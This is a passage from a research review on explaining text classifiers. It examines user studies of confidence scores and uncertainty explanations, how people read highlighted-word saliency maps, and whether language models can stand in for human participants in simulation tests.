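The groups also differed in how they were selected. Workers in the explanation group first took a short lesson on reading the charts, and Papantonis and Belle kept only those who answered at least two of three questions about it correctly. The other groups were not filtered this way, so the explanation group may have contained more careful people.

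The result agrees with Hase and Bansal's. Their only clear gain for a single dataset came from LIME on income data, where every case again had the same few attributes, unlike in film reviews.

A more basic limitation is that the test did not measure whether workers could predict the model's uncertainty. Workers in the second group saw the model's confidence in 28 cases and could have learned from them which kinds of people it classified with low confidence. The study therefore suggests that confidence scores are a poor way to teach people which label a model will choose, but leaves open whether they teach people when the model will be uncertain.

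Workers who saw the model's predictions and confidence scores rated their reliance on the model about 10% higher when it was confident. This difference almost disappeared in the two groups that had more information. With the model's help, all four groups judged between 78% and 80% of the salaries correctly, so understanding the model better did not lead to better decisions.

Workers who saw explanations rated their own understanding about 8% higher than workers in either group given only uncertainty figures, but not significantly higher than workers who saw predictions alone. Papantonis and Belle suggest that seeing the model's uncertainty made people more cautious about claiming to understand it.

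### Sentences about conflicting passages

Sun and colleagues worked on fact-checking. A language model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. This makes it a text classifier with three classes, although its input has several parts that can contradict each other. Their method has four steps:

1. **Measure the uncertainty.** They compute the entropy of the probabilities for the three classes.
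2. **Find linked passages.** A language model contains many attention heads, each of which calculates how strongly every word draws on every other word. Sun and colleagues take the head in the final layer that matters most for the answer. They use it to score links between the claim and each piece of evidence, and between the two pieces of evidence. A clustering algorithm groups strongly linked words, and neighbouring words in a group form a passage.
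3. **Label the links.** Another language model, GPT-4o, marks each pair of passages as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. **Write the explanation.** The fact-checking model receives the three highest-scoring pairs and describes how each affects its certainty.

A second version also steers the model while it writes. In 100 attention heads, it cuts the relative weight of everything outside the chosen passages to 1%.

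The second step selects passages that matter for the answer, which may not be the ones that made the model uncertain. No step measures whether a pair of passages raises or lowers the uncertainty, and the model generates that claim when it writes the sentences. By contrast, anyone can test an uncertain word by deleting it and checking whether confidence rises.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) includes a flawed explanation that treats the same headline as both contradicting and supporting a claim. The claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, and the model judged it false with 31% certainty. (The certainty score comes from entropy, so it can fall below 50% even with only two possible verdicts.) One piece of evidence was a headline denying that a professor had made the claim. According to the explanation, the headline contradicts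 the claim, which makes the model more certain that the claim is false. The explanation then quotes a fragment of the same headline, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as agreeing with the claim and making the model less certain.

A human reader would see no conflict here, because the headline repeats the claim only to deny it. The sentences alone don't show whether the shared wording confused the model. If it did, the explanation has revealed a flaw in the model, but if not, the explanation is misleading.

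### Whether the sentences match the model's uncertainty

Sun and colleagues tested this by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into the input. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention the inserted words that change the model's uncertainty a lot than those that hardly change it. The researchers tested three language models on two datasets, one of health claims and one of claims from fact-checking websites. They made 12 altered versions of each of 600 inputs per dataset and calculated the correlation between the change in uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned the new word.

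In the baseline, each model was asked to find the relevant passages and explain its own uncertainty. The correlations were all negative, from −0.03 to −0.13, so the explanations tended to mention words that made less difference. Supplying the passages raised the correlations to between 0.01 and 0.09, and steering raised them to between 0.02 and 0.10. With steering, the correlation was clearly above zero for all three models on the fact-checking claims, but for only one on the health claims.

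The method consistently improves on the baseline, but the correlations are very small. Even at the highest, 0.10, whether the explanation mentions a word accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how much that word changed the uncertainty. The method improved less on the baseline with a version of DeepSeek-R1, a newer kind of model that reasons at length before answering. On the health claims, the baseline already reached a correlation of 0.12 with this model, and the full method reached 0.18.

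Some of the weakness comes from mistakes in the earlier steps. When Sun and colleagues checked 150 pairs by hand, 35 contained an incomplete passage, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o had mislabeled 21 pairs, and 13 of these errors appeared in the final explanations. The models also left out most of the pairs they were given, mentioning at most 44% of them in the main experiments.

### What people made of the sentences

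Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes both fact-checking studies, distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness to the model's computation, its plausibility to a reader, and its usefulness for a goal. The test with inserted words measures faithfulness, and Sun and colleagues' human study measured plausibility.

Twelve people each ranked three explanations for ten claims. One explanation came from the baseline and the other two came from the two versions of the new method. Sun and colleagues report that participants ranked the new method first about twice as often as the baseline. But two of the three explanations came from the new method, so random rankings would have given the same result:

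| Quality | Baseline ranked first | Either new version ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from random rankings | 33% | 67% |
| Overall quality | 33% | 68% |
| Coverage | 28% | 72% |
| Consistency | 29% | 72% |
| Helpfulness | 28% | 73% |
| No redundancy | 25% | 76% |

(Some rows add up to slightly more than 100%, probably because participants could give tied ranks.)

For overall quality, the result is almost exactly what chance would produce, and the average ranks were close, at 1.97 for the baseline and 1.91 and 1.93 for the new versions, where 1 is best. The other leads are small for 120 rankings. Participants agreed very little with each other on most questions.

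The display may also have favoured the new method. It highlighted the parts of the claim and evidence that were supposedly most important to the model's certainty. If these parts were the passages from the second step, the new explanations would have matched the highlights more often than the baseline explanations did.

Warren and colleagues then ran a larger study to test whether these sentences are useful. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two pieces of evidence that participants could open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw sentences explaining the uncertainty, another saw sentences explaining the verdict, and a control group saw only the verdict and the score. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

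| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 3.3 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 3.9 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 3.8 |

People found both kinds of sentence more helpful than the score alone, but neither significantly changed how often they used correct or wrong verdicts. The gap between those two rates was 37 points in the control group, 37 with explanations of the verdict and 39 with explanations of the uncertainty. Warren and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty hard to follow, and one called them "very contradictory and confused".

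The certainty score affected participants' choices. They used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, even though the high-certainty verdicts in this experiment were no more likely to be correct. Explaining why the model was uncertain had no measurable effect on their choices.

Participants in this study could see the model's verdict and its certainty on screen, so they didn't have to predict either. In early trials, they were asked whether the claim was true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then changed the question to whether to use the verdict. Participants still named the evidence as a basis for their decision more often than anything else on the screen.

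The sentences did reduce how much of the evidence people read. In the control group, 83% of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, compared with 55% of those who saw explanations of the uncertainty and 57% who saw explanations of the verdict. Many people seem to have used the sentences as a summary of the evidence, which saves time but is risky when a sentence quotes only part of a headline.

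## How readers judge the strength of highlighted words

Highlighted words can help people predict a classifier only if readers interpret the shades correctly. The shade directly shows how much each word counted, so highlights seem harder to misread than sentences. But if readers think "dreadful" counted for more than its shade indicates, they will overestimate how much it lowered the classifier's confidence, even if the word's score is correct.

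### Rating the same shade on different words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people read shaded words. They showed 50 Mechanical Turk workers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with each word in a lighter or darker shade of red. Workers learned that an AI was judging the sentiment and that darker words had influenced it more. For each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important one randomly chosen word was to the model, which produced 7,500 ratings in total.

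The shades were random and did not come from a classifier, so long words were no darker than short ones on average. If people rated long words higher, the difference had to come from the readers themselves.

No rating is objectively correct for a given shade, since medium red could reasonably be a 4 or a 5. Schuff and colleagues therefore checked whether people rated the same shade differently depending on things that shouldn't matter. They used a statistical model that estimated a curve for each property of the word or sentence and allowed for workers who rated everything high or low.

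Shade had by far the largest effect. The F statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance variation, was 729 for shade and below 5 for each other property alone. But several other properties did shift the ratings:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than more neutral ones.
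- A word got a lower rating if more of the other words in its sentence were darker.
- Ratings rose gradually over the session.

Longer words may look more important because their coloured area is larger. Sentiment probably affects ratings because people mix their own opinion of a word with what the colour shows. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter.

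That worker was being reasonable, because the question asked what people thought was important to the model, and random shades often highlight words that no sensible classifier would use. Someone who doubts the display may rely on their own judgment instead, so random shades could exaggerate this bias.

### How large the shifts are

A second experiment gives a rough idea of how large these effects are. Twenty-five German speakers rated words in German sentences and were told that the AI was checking facts. The statistical model put their ratings on a continuous scale, on which one rating point corresponds to about 1.7 units on average.

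A capital first letter raised a word's perceived strength by 0.41 units, or about a quarter of a rating point. Full capitals raised it by 1.91 units, or about one point, but the 95% interval runs from almost zero to more than two points. Words like "today" scored about one point higher than punctuation marks of the same shade. Shifts like these could change which of two similarly shaded words looks stronger, but they would rarely make a pale word look stronger than a dark one.

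### The effect of neighbouring words

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of rating task to test whether the shade of one word affects how people read the next. The texts were 150 sentences from Wikipedia, and the AI was supposedly deciding whether each one was a fact. The study analysed ratings from 64 workers who saw random shades and 36 who saw shades based on SHAP scores from a real model.

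The researchers expected the effect to depend on whether the two words formed a phrase, meaning that they belonged together grammatically and appeared together unusually often, like "ice hockey". In "New York since", "York" forms a phrase with "New" but not with "since".

| Neighbouring word | Random shades | SHAP shades |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | Rating moves towards the neighbour's shade | No clear effect |
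| Left, different phrase | Rating moves away from it | No clear effect |
| Right, same phrase | No clear effect | Towards it for pale words, away from it for medium ones |
| Right, different phrase | Rating moves away from it | No clear effect |

When shades were assigned at random, a medium-red "York" seemed more important next to a dark "New" and less important next to a dark unrelated word. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people view a phrase as a unit, so importance spreads from one word to the other, but that they compare unrelated words with each other.

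With SHAP shades, the only clear effect came from the other side of the phrase. Jacovi and colleagues think this may be because SHAP scores within a sentence depend on each other. The smaller number of workers may also have hidden some effects. Together, the two experiments are reasonable evidence that people don't read each word's shade separately, but they don't show how to predict which way a neighbouring word will shift a rating. Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as only a "proof of existence".

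### Which biases recur

The next table shows whether each property had a statistically significant effect on ratings of ordinary shaded words. It covers these four experiments and a third by Schuff and colleagues, in which 60 new workers saw integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment classifier.

| Property | Reviews, random | German, random | Reviews, real scores | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
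|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Point in the session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rank of the shade in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Strength of sentiment | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested | Not tested |

Only word length had an effect in all five. The evidence on sentiment is weaker, because its effect was significant with random shades but narrowly missed significance with real scores (p = 0.06). People may rely more on their own opinions when the highlights make no sense, but the difference could also be chance.

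### Bar charts and corrected colours

The third experiment also tested two remedies, a bar for each word and corrected shading. Each worker saw 50 sentences with each remedy and 50 with ordinary shading, and the workers gave 9,000 ratings in total.

The bars appeared in a separate area from the text and were equally wide, so a long word no longer had more colour. This reduced the estimated effect of word length to almost zero. But a bar still seemed less important when other bars in the sentence were taller. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to prevent this, since every bar had the same fixed minimum and maximum. A word's position in the sentence also affected ratings of bars, although it had not affected ratings of shaded words.

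The colour correction used the statistical model from the first experiment to predict how important readers would think each word was. A program compared this prediction with the one for a reference word of the same shade. It made the word paler if readers were likely to overrate it and darker if they were likely to underrate it. The program went through the sentence repeatedly, because changing one word's shade affects the comparisons for the others.

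According to the statistical model, the correction removed between 76% and 100% of the bias in the printed examples. The workers' ratings were less encouraging. They no longer rose over the session, but the rise with ordinary shading was not significant in this experiment either, so there may have been little to correct. Word length still affected the ratings, though in a different pattern. Sentence length and sentiment had significant effects only with corrected shading.

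The correction may have caused these new biases. It was based on ratings of random shades, so it adjusted for sentence length and sentiment even though neither clearly mattered with real scores. The reference word was also unusual, at about 25 letters long in a four-word sentence, because the researchers chose it from random combinations of properties instead of from typical text. The evidence supports bars more than this correction, but only as a remedy for the effect of word length.

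Readers may not like bars under the words, however. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to classify 200 research abstracts each, with a model's attention weights shown in different ways. For systematic reviews, the experts rated bars 1.75 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.58 for background colour. They also reported more effort and frustration with bars. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the ratings don't show which format the experts read more accurately.

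Judging the strength of highlighted words more accurately may not help people predict the classifier. Schuff's 2026 prediction experiment found no clear difference between heat maps and bar charts, so any benefit from removing the word-length bias was too small for that experiment to detect.

### What this implies for important and uncertain words

Neither rating study tested uncertain words or asked people to predict a model's output, so the following points are inferences.

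Readers may overrate long or emotional words in either format. "Dreadful" is strongly negative and has eight letters, the length at which ratings peaked in the first experiment. When it is highlighted as an uncertain word in a positive review, readers could think it lowered the classifier's confidence more than it did. But they could also overrate "hilarious" as an important word, since it is long and emotional too, so this bias doesn't clearly favour one format.

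Negations are more likely to cause trouble when a display highlights uncertain words, since they stood out among those words in Chen and colleagues' study. "Not" is short, so readers may underrate it, and it means little without the word it negates. One of Schuff and colleagues' workers complained similarly about having to rate "it" separately from "care of it". If a classifier labels a review containing "not good" as positive, a display might mark "good" as important in blue and "not" as uncertain in green. The reader would then have to combine two colours with opposite meanings within one phrase. The experiments on neighbouring words used only one colour, so they can't show how people would do this.

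The colour scale also matters when a display shows both important and uncertain words. Uncertain words tend to affect the confidence less, as in Nguyen's deletion test, so they would usually be paler on a shared scale. The darker words around them could make them seem weaker still. Some workers in the rating study treated very pale words as if they had no colour. Separate scales would make the uncertain words visible, but a weak uncertain word could then look as strong as a strong important one.

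These biases matter little when a reader only has to say whether deleting a word will raise the classifier's confidence, but more when the evidence is nearly balanced or the reader has to say how far the confidence will move. Chen and colleagues asked workers to rate how much deleting the uncertain words could change the confidence, so these biases could have affected the workers' answers.

### Reading more into a highlight than it contains

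Readers can judge a word's strength correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants generally understood what each chart showed, but when a chart lacked information they wanted, they often answered based on assumptions. Seeing more charts didn't reliably correct these assumptions. In a second study with 316 people, participants were better at recognising unsupported conclusions when a chatbot first explained what a chart could not show and then offered a suitable one.

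Readers can make similar mistakes with highlighted words. A leave-one-out score, for example, doesn't show what would happen if someone replaced the word with a milder one or deleted a second word too. The colour doesn't indicate this limit, so readers may assume that the score also applies to those changes.

Other readers find highlights meaningless. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare highlighted words with written explanations from a fake-review detector. People found the written explanations easier to understand, by an average of 1.31 on a scale from −2 to +2. Many thought the highlighted words were chosen arbitrarily, and one said of the highlighting, "I cannot understand what it means".

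This preference doesn't show that people learned more about the detector from the written explanations. A language model wrote them using instructions based on how ten interviewees said they recognise fake reviews, so the explanations would have sounded sensible even if the detector used other clues. Participants' ratings of satisfaction and understandability were also almost perfectly correlated, which suggests that both ratings reflected one overall preference.

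An odd highlight may accurately reflect how the classifier works, but it can also come from the scoring method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines whether scoring methods favour certain kinds of word or certain positions in the text. If a method scores some words too high and readers overrate the same words, the errors add up, and better colours or bars can correct only the readers' error.

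Highlighting uncertain words can make people more likely to accept an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people a language model's answers to eight medical questions, half of them wrong. One group saw red shading on words that the model had given a low probability when writing the answer. These words are uncertain in a different sense from Chen and colleagues', because they are in the model's output, not its input. People who saw the shading agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who didn't, and were no more accurate. Some called the shading an "attention guide" and others called it "visual noise".

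The increase in agreement was only just statistically significant, and the study compared many outcomes, so the result needs to be replicated. It is still a reason to test whether readers treat highlighted uncertain words as a warning, or assume the system has already checked itself and trust the unmarked words more.

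## Language models in place of human participants

Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive, so samples are often too small to detect a modest gain. Some researchers instead give the test to a language model, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply. But a language model can often do the classifier's task itself, which makes its score hard to interpret.

### Simulated users trained for the purpose

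Some earlier simulated participants were models trained for the task rather than general language models. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022; a different team from the one that compared important and uncertain words) trained a separate model for each kind of explanation to predict the classifier's output from cases and their explanations. Each model's accuracy on new cases measures how much that kind of explanation reveals about the output.

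They checked the method against Hase and Bansal's results on the income data. The ranges cover models trained on 16 to 1,000 examples.

| Explanation | Trained models | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94–100% | 81.9% |
| Anchor | 89–95% | 75.8% |
| None | 82–89% | 70.7% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the trained models scored much higher. They also had an easier task, because they saw an explanation of the case they had to predict, and participants in Hase and Bansal's forward test did not. LIME's weights add up to an estimate of the classifier's output, so a model can predict that output by learning to add them.

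Chen, Johnson and colleagues also ran new tests with Mechanical Turk workers, 20 for each explanation. In one, participants said whether raising one attribute of a case would raise the classifier's output. The trained models scored at least 93% with LIME and between 52% and 65% with other explanations or none. People scored 69% with LIME and between 41% and 49% otherwise. Large differences in the models' scores between explanations therefore predicted large differences in people's scores. They recommend using simulation to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests, and warn that small differences may not carry over to people.

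### How a language model takes the test

A general language model does not have to be trained separately for each explanation. The researcher puts what a participant would see into a prompt, and the model outputs a label. Poché and colleagues call a model in this role a simulator.

Their test resembles Hase and Bansal's forward test. The simulator reads 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, then predicts the outputs for 20 new texts, one at a time. The classifier got half of the 40 texts wrong. Only the learning texts come with explanations, of one of three kinds:

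- word attributions, which score how far each word supported the output
- concepts, which are recurring patterns in the classifier's internal representation, described by the words that activate them most, such as "Dentistry" and "teeth"
- rationales, which are sentences that another language model wrote to justify each output

In one control condition, the simulator saw the task description and class names but no learning texts. In the other, it also saw the 20 learning texts and outputs, without explanations.

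Four openly available models served as simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. The texts were film reviews, news articles, short biographies labeled by occupation, and texts labeled by emotion. Poché and colleagues divided them into ten tasks and drew 50 random sets of texts for each task, so each simulator made about 10,000 predictions in each condition.

### Small gains from every kind of explanation

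Qwen, Gemma and Phi averaged about 64% to 68% in each condition. Concepts generally raised their scores by 1 to 3 points. Word attributions produced a significant gain only for Qwen, and rationales produced no reliable gain for any of the three. Llama did worse with every kind of explanation, and the drop was significant in four of five comparisons.

Poché and colleagues compared ten methods of scoring words, including LIME and integrated gradients, and found no significant difference between any two. LIME came first, but its average lead over each of the others was only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

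The choice of method has sometimes mattered a lot with human participants. In Lu and colleagues' crowd test on film reviews, integrated gradients scored about twice as high as LIME. But those workers saw highlighted words from the text they had to label, so well-chosen words could reveal the label. Poché and colleagues' simulators had to apply what they had learned from one set of texts to another, and better-chosen words didn't measurably help them.

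### Why 70% is possible without seeing the classifier

On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% from the class names alone, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. That minimum follows from the balance of the test:

score = 0.5 × (share of correct outputs matched) + 0.5 × (share of wrong outputs matched)

For a score of 0.7, the two shares must add up to 1.4. The first can't exceed 1, so the second is at least 0.4. If the simulator matched only 90% of the correct outputs, it would have to match 50% of the wrong ones.

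Being good at the task doesn't explain this. Suppose there are two classes and a simulator judges 80% of texts correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the classifier's. It matches 80% of the classifier's correct outputs and 20% of its wrong ones, which averages 50%. A simulator that judged 95% correctly would also score 50%. A simulator can reach 70% only if its mistakes fall on the same texts as the classifier's.

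Some of these shared mistakes may be reasonable answers. In one task, the options were "professor", "psychologist" and "teacher", and a biography of a psychology professor fits at least two of these. If the dataset has one label and the classifier chose the other, a simulator could easily choose the same label as the classifier.

Film reviews gave the opposite result. On IMDB, the simulators matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, with or without explanations. With class names alone, they named the true sentiment more than 90% of the time. They behaved as if they had been asked for the review's sentiment instead of the classifier's prediction. We can therefore learn very little from the IMDB scores about the quality of the explanations.

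When Poché and colleagues gave Qwen clearer instructions, telling it to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree", its scores generally fell.

The content of the explanations often made no difference either. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against that class. The first description is plainly more useful, but the average score was 71.2% with both methods.

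Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators mostly solved the classification task directly and that explanations changed their answers only slightly. They call this the shortcut hypothesis. It is consistent with the answers from any two conditions agreeing 77% to 90% of the time. They add that the explanations may still have had some influence. This test can't show whether the gains were small because the explanations contained little useful information or because the simulators made little use of it.

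All four simulators had fewer than 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, which makes them weak by 2026 standards. A stronger model may be better at following an instruction to predict the classifier's mistakes, but it would also be better at judging the text itself, so the shortcut would still be available.

### Why hiding the class names creates another problem

*ConSim* had already tried to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with codes such as "Class_0", so that the simulator first has to work out what each code stands for.

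But this rewards explanations that leak the class names. Once an explanation reveals that "Class_0" means "surgeon", the simulator can again sort biographies by occupation, and its score rises towards what it would have been with the names visible.

Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only named the class behind each code, and the results show the size of this effect. When codes replaced the class names, this explanation beat no explanation by 13.8 points and the best real concept method by 2.2 points. When the class names were visible, it beat no explanation by 0.2 points, which wasn't significant.

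Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't be enough to hide them, because other words, including the highlighted ones, can reveal what the classes are. If "hilarious" and "superb" keep appearing as evidence for Class_1, the simulator can infer that Class_1 means "positive". A gain from highlighted words in a test with hidden names could come entirely from this inference.

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations for future tests:

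- Include more of the classifier's errors than would occur naturally.
- Add an explanation that only leaks the labels, and check whether real explanations beat it.
- Use several simulators, report their results separately and give more weight to the better ones.
- Repeat the test with enough random samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve itself.

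The last of these is probably the most important for sentiment tests. The IMDB test already balanced right and wrong outputs, but its scores were still uninformative because the reviews were too easy to judge. Arora and colleagues chose fake hotel reviews for their human participants for a similar reason.

### Important words and important sentences

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth found much larger gains, but for question answering. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, was given a question and one model's answer, and predicted how that model would answer a second question about the same passage. It made 1,204 predictions for each model, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

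For example, the model answered "Arthur Woolf" when asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. In the word-level explanation, the most important word was "Arthur". The sentence-level explanation contained the whole sentence about Woolf and his engine.

The table shows the gain in the percentage of answers predicted exactly. The last two columns cover only Llama-3-8B, one of the three models, and count the predictions that became right and those that became wrong when GPT-5-mini saw the explanation.

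| Explanation | Gain across three models (points) | Became right | Became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −1.1 to +0.6 | 58 | 62 |
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 | 265 | 61 |
| That sentence plus its top word | +8.1 to +8.9 | 167 | 58 |
| The same evidence, reworded by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 | 57 | 37 |
| Justification written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 | 90 | 51 |
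| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 | 332 | 43 |

Single highlighted words affected GPT-5-mini's predictions but didn't make them more accurate overall. They changed 120 predictions from wrong to right or from right to wrong, in about equal numbers.

The quoted sentences may have raised accuracy by supplying text from the passage, rather than by improving GPT-5-mini's understanding of the model. Hong and Roth write that the predictor receives the original input, but the prompts they print contain only the questions, the answer and the explanation. If the passage was missing, a quoted sentence could have helped GPT-5-mini answer the second question. Even randomly chosen sentences raised its accuracy by about 4.5 points for Llama. The sentence with the most influence on the model raised it by 16.9 points, so the choice of sentence also mattered.

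Adding the top word to the same sentence roughly halved Llama's gain, so missing text can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the extra word drew attention back to the first question, but Hong and Roth didn't test this.

The step-by-step reasoning also contained a lot of information about the passage, not just the model. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama, and by 16.3 and 20.1 points when predicting the other two models. Qwen's reasoning was slightly more useful for predicting Llama than for predicting Qwen. For example, a reader who learns that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine" can guess that any competent model will decline to give the office's founding date.

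The size of the gains depended on the simulator. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama's most important sentences fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. Step-by-step reasoning still produced a gain of 17.9 points, and single words still made no difference.

Hong and Roth also trained a smaller model to imitate each question-answering model, with or without explanations in the training data, and then tested it on new questions without explanations. Training with important words or sentences changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. It apparently learned nothing from them that it could use later, like Arora and colleagues' participants with most types of highlights. Training with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral.

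### What carries over to text classifiers

The poor result for single words in question answering doesn't apply directly to sentiment classification. In question answering, the second question is usually about something else, so knowing that "Arthur" mattered for the first doesn't help with it. A sentiment classifier chooses between the same two labels every time, so "dreadful" is evidence for "negative" in the next review as well. A single word can also have an obvious meaning on its own, as the uncertain words in film reviews often did.

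The need for context probably carries over, especially for words like "not", which supports Chen, Du and Ji's suggestion of scoring larger pieces of text. Leave-one-out can score sentences with the same formula. Deleting a whole sentence also usually leaves grammatical text, which makes the classifier's new output easier to trust.

Sun's thesis describes a further limit of single words for classifiers that compare two texts. In its fact-checking example, the most important words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but these don't show which part of the evidence the classifier matched with which part of the claim. Pairs of phrases can show this, for example by linking "the most populous county in the USA" in one text with "Los Angeles County" in the other. In the thesis, phrase pairs did best on most measures of quality, but there was a trade-off between how well they reflected the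 classifier's behaviour and how closely they agreed with the words people had marked as relevant.

A classifier like BERT produces only probabilities, so it has no direct equivalent of step-by-step reasoning. Another model could write a rationale for the classifier, but the rationale would be that model's guess. Poché and colleagues tested rationales of this kind and found no reliable gain.

### People and language models on the same questions

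Hong and Roth gave similar tests to people and language models in their "robot" study, which makes it the best check on whether models can replace people. Three language models answered yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and explained their answers, either with step-by-step reasoning or a justification afterwards. The participants then predicted each model's answer to a changed version of the question. There were seven kinds of changes, such as swapping "all" for "some" or adding background facts.

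Two language models, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, acted as participants. The human participants saw only a sample of questions and explanations from GPT-4, and their accuracy rose by 2 points, from about 61%. The gains for the language models look far larger, averaging about 31 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1.

Most of this difference comes from the rules. People had to answer yes or no every time. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. An explanation could therefore raise a language model's score just by making it more willing to answer:

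overall accuracy = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions

In one condition, GPT-4.1 answered 76.8% of the questions without explanations and got 86.0% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 66.0%. With explanations, it answered 91.9% and got 88.1% of those right, which raised overall accuracy by about 15 points, to about 81%. About 13 of those points came from answering more questions, since overall accuracy would have reached 79% even if accuracy on answered questions had stayed at 86.0%.

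Across all 14 combinations of question type and explanation for GPT-4's answers, adding explanations increased the share of questions GPT-4.1 answered, by 17 points on average, but increased its accuracy on those questions by less than 3 points.

That figure may understate the benefit, because the extra questions GPT-4.1 answered were probably harder. The comparison is also fairer if each unanswered question gets half credit, as if GPT-4.1 had flipped a coin. Its average gain is then about 9 points, well above the 2 points for people. These averages are approximate because the published figures contain some errors. In one row, GPT-4.1 gets 56.1% of all questions right after answering only 52.8% of them.

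Explanations therefore helped both people and language models a little overall, but their results otherwise had little in common. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, did so about 57% of the time in both phases. If people match GPT-4's answers 61% of the time, a language model matches those answers 84% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, people and the model will agree on 58% of questions. The observed agreement is about the same, so there is no sign that the same questions were hard for both people and language models.

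People and GPT-4.1 also differed in which questions explanations helped them with. People gained most on questions with added background facts (6 points). GPT-4.1 gained only 1 or 2 points on those questions, most of which it had answered correctly without help. The result for people rests on 100 answers in each phase, so the 6-point gain is a difference of six answers and could be luck.

### Explanations that mislead a simulator

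In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger simulators on a different kind of explanation. They first collected puzzling behaviour by language models and tested what caused it. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b".

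The simulator, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. Simulators from OpenAI and Google gave the same result.

The tools' descriptions changed individual predictions, but the misleading ones cancelled out the helpful ones. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had a real effect.

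Leave-one-out scores don't have this gap, because each score is itself the measured effect of an edit, though only of deleting that one word.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. These explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong, so they helped weak simulators but misled strong ones. A rough explanation does little harm to a weak simulator's predictions, which are already poor, but it may lead a strong simulator to replace a good prediction with a bad one. The same explanation could therefore look useful or harmful depending on which simulator a researcher chose.

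People can be misled in this way too. In the "robot" study, an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. One participant concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction. Sun's thesis warns that explanations that read well but don't reflect the model can give users unjustified confidence. Simulated tests that record only accuracy would not detect this.

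### When a simulated participant can stand in for a person

Simulators are most useful for finding faults in a test before people take it. A simulator given only the texts and class names can show whether the outputs are predictable without knowledge of the classifier. One given only the explanations can show whether they reveal the answer. Neither check requires the simulator to reason like a person, and both take little enough compute to run on every question.

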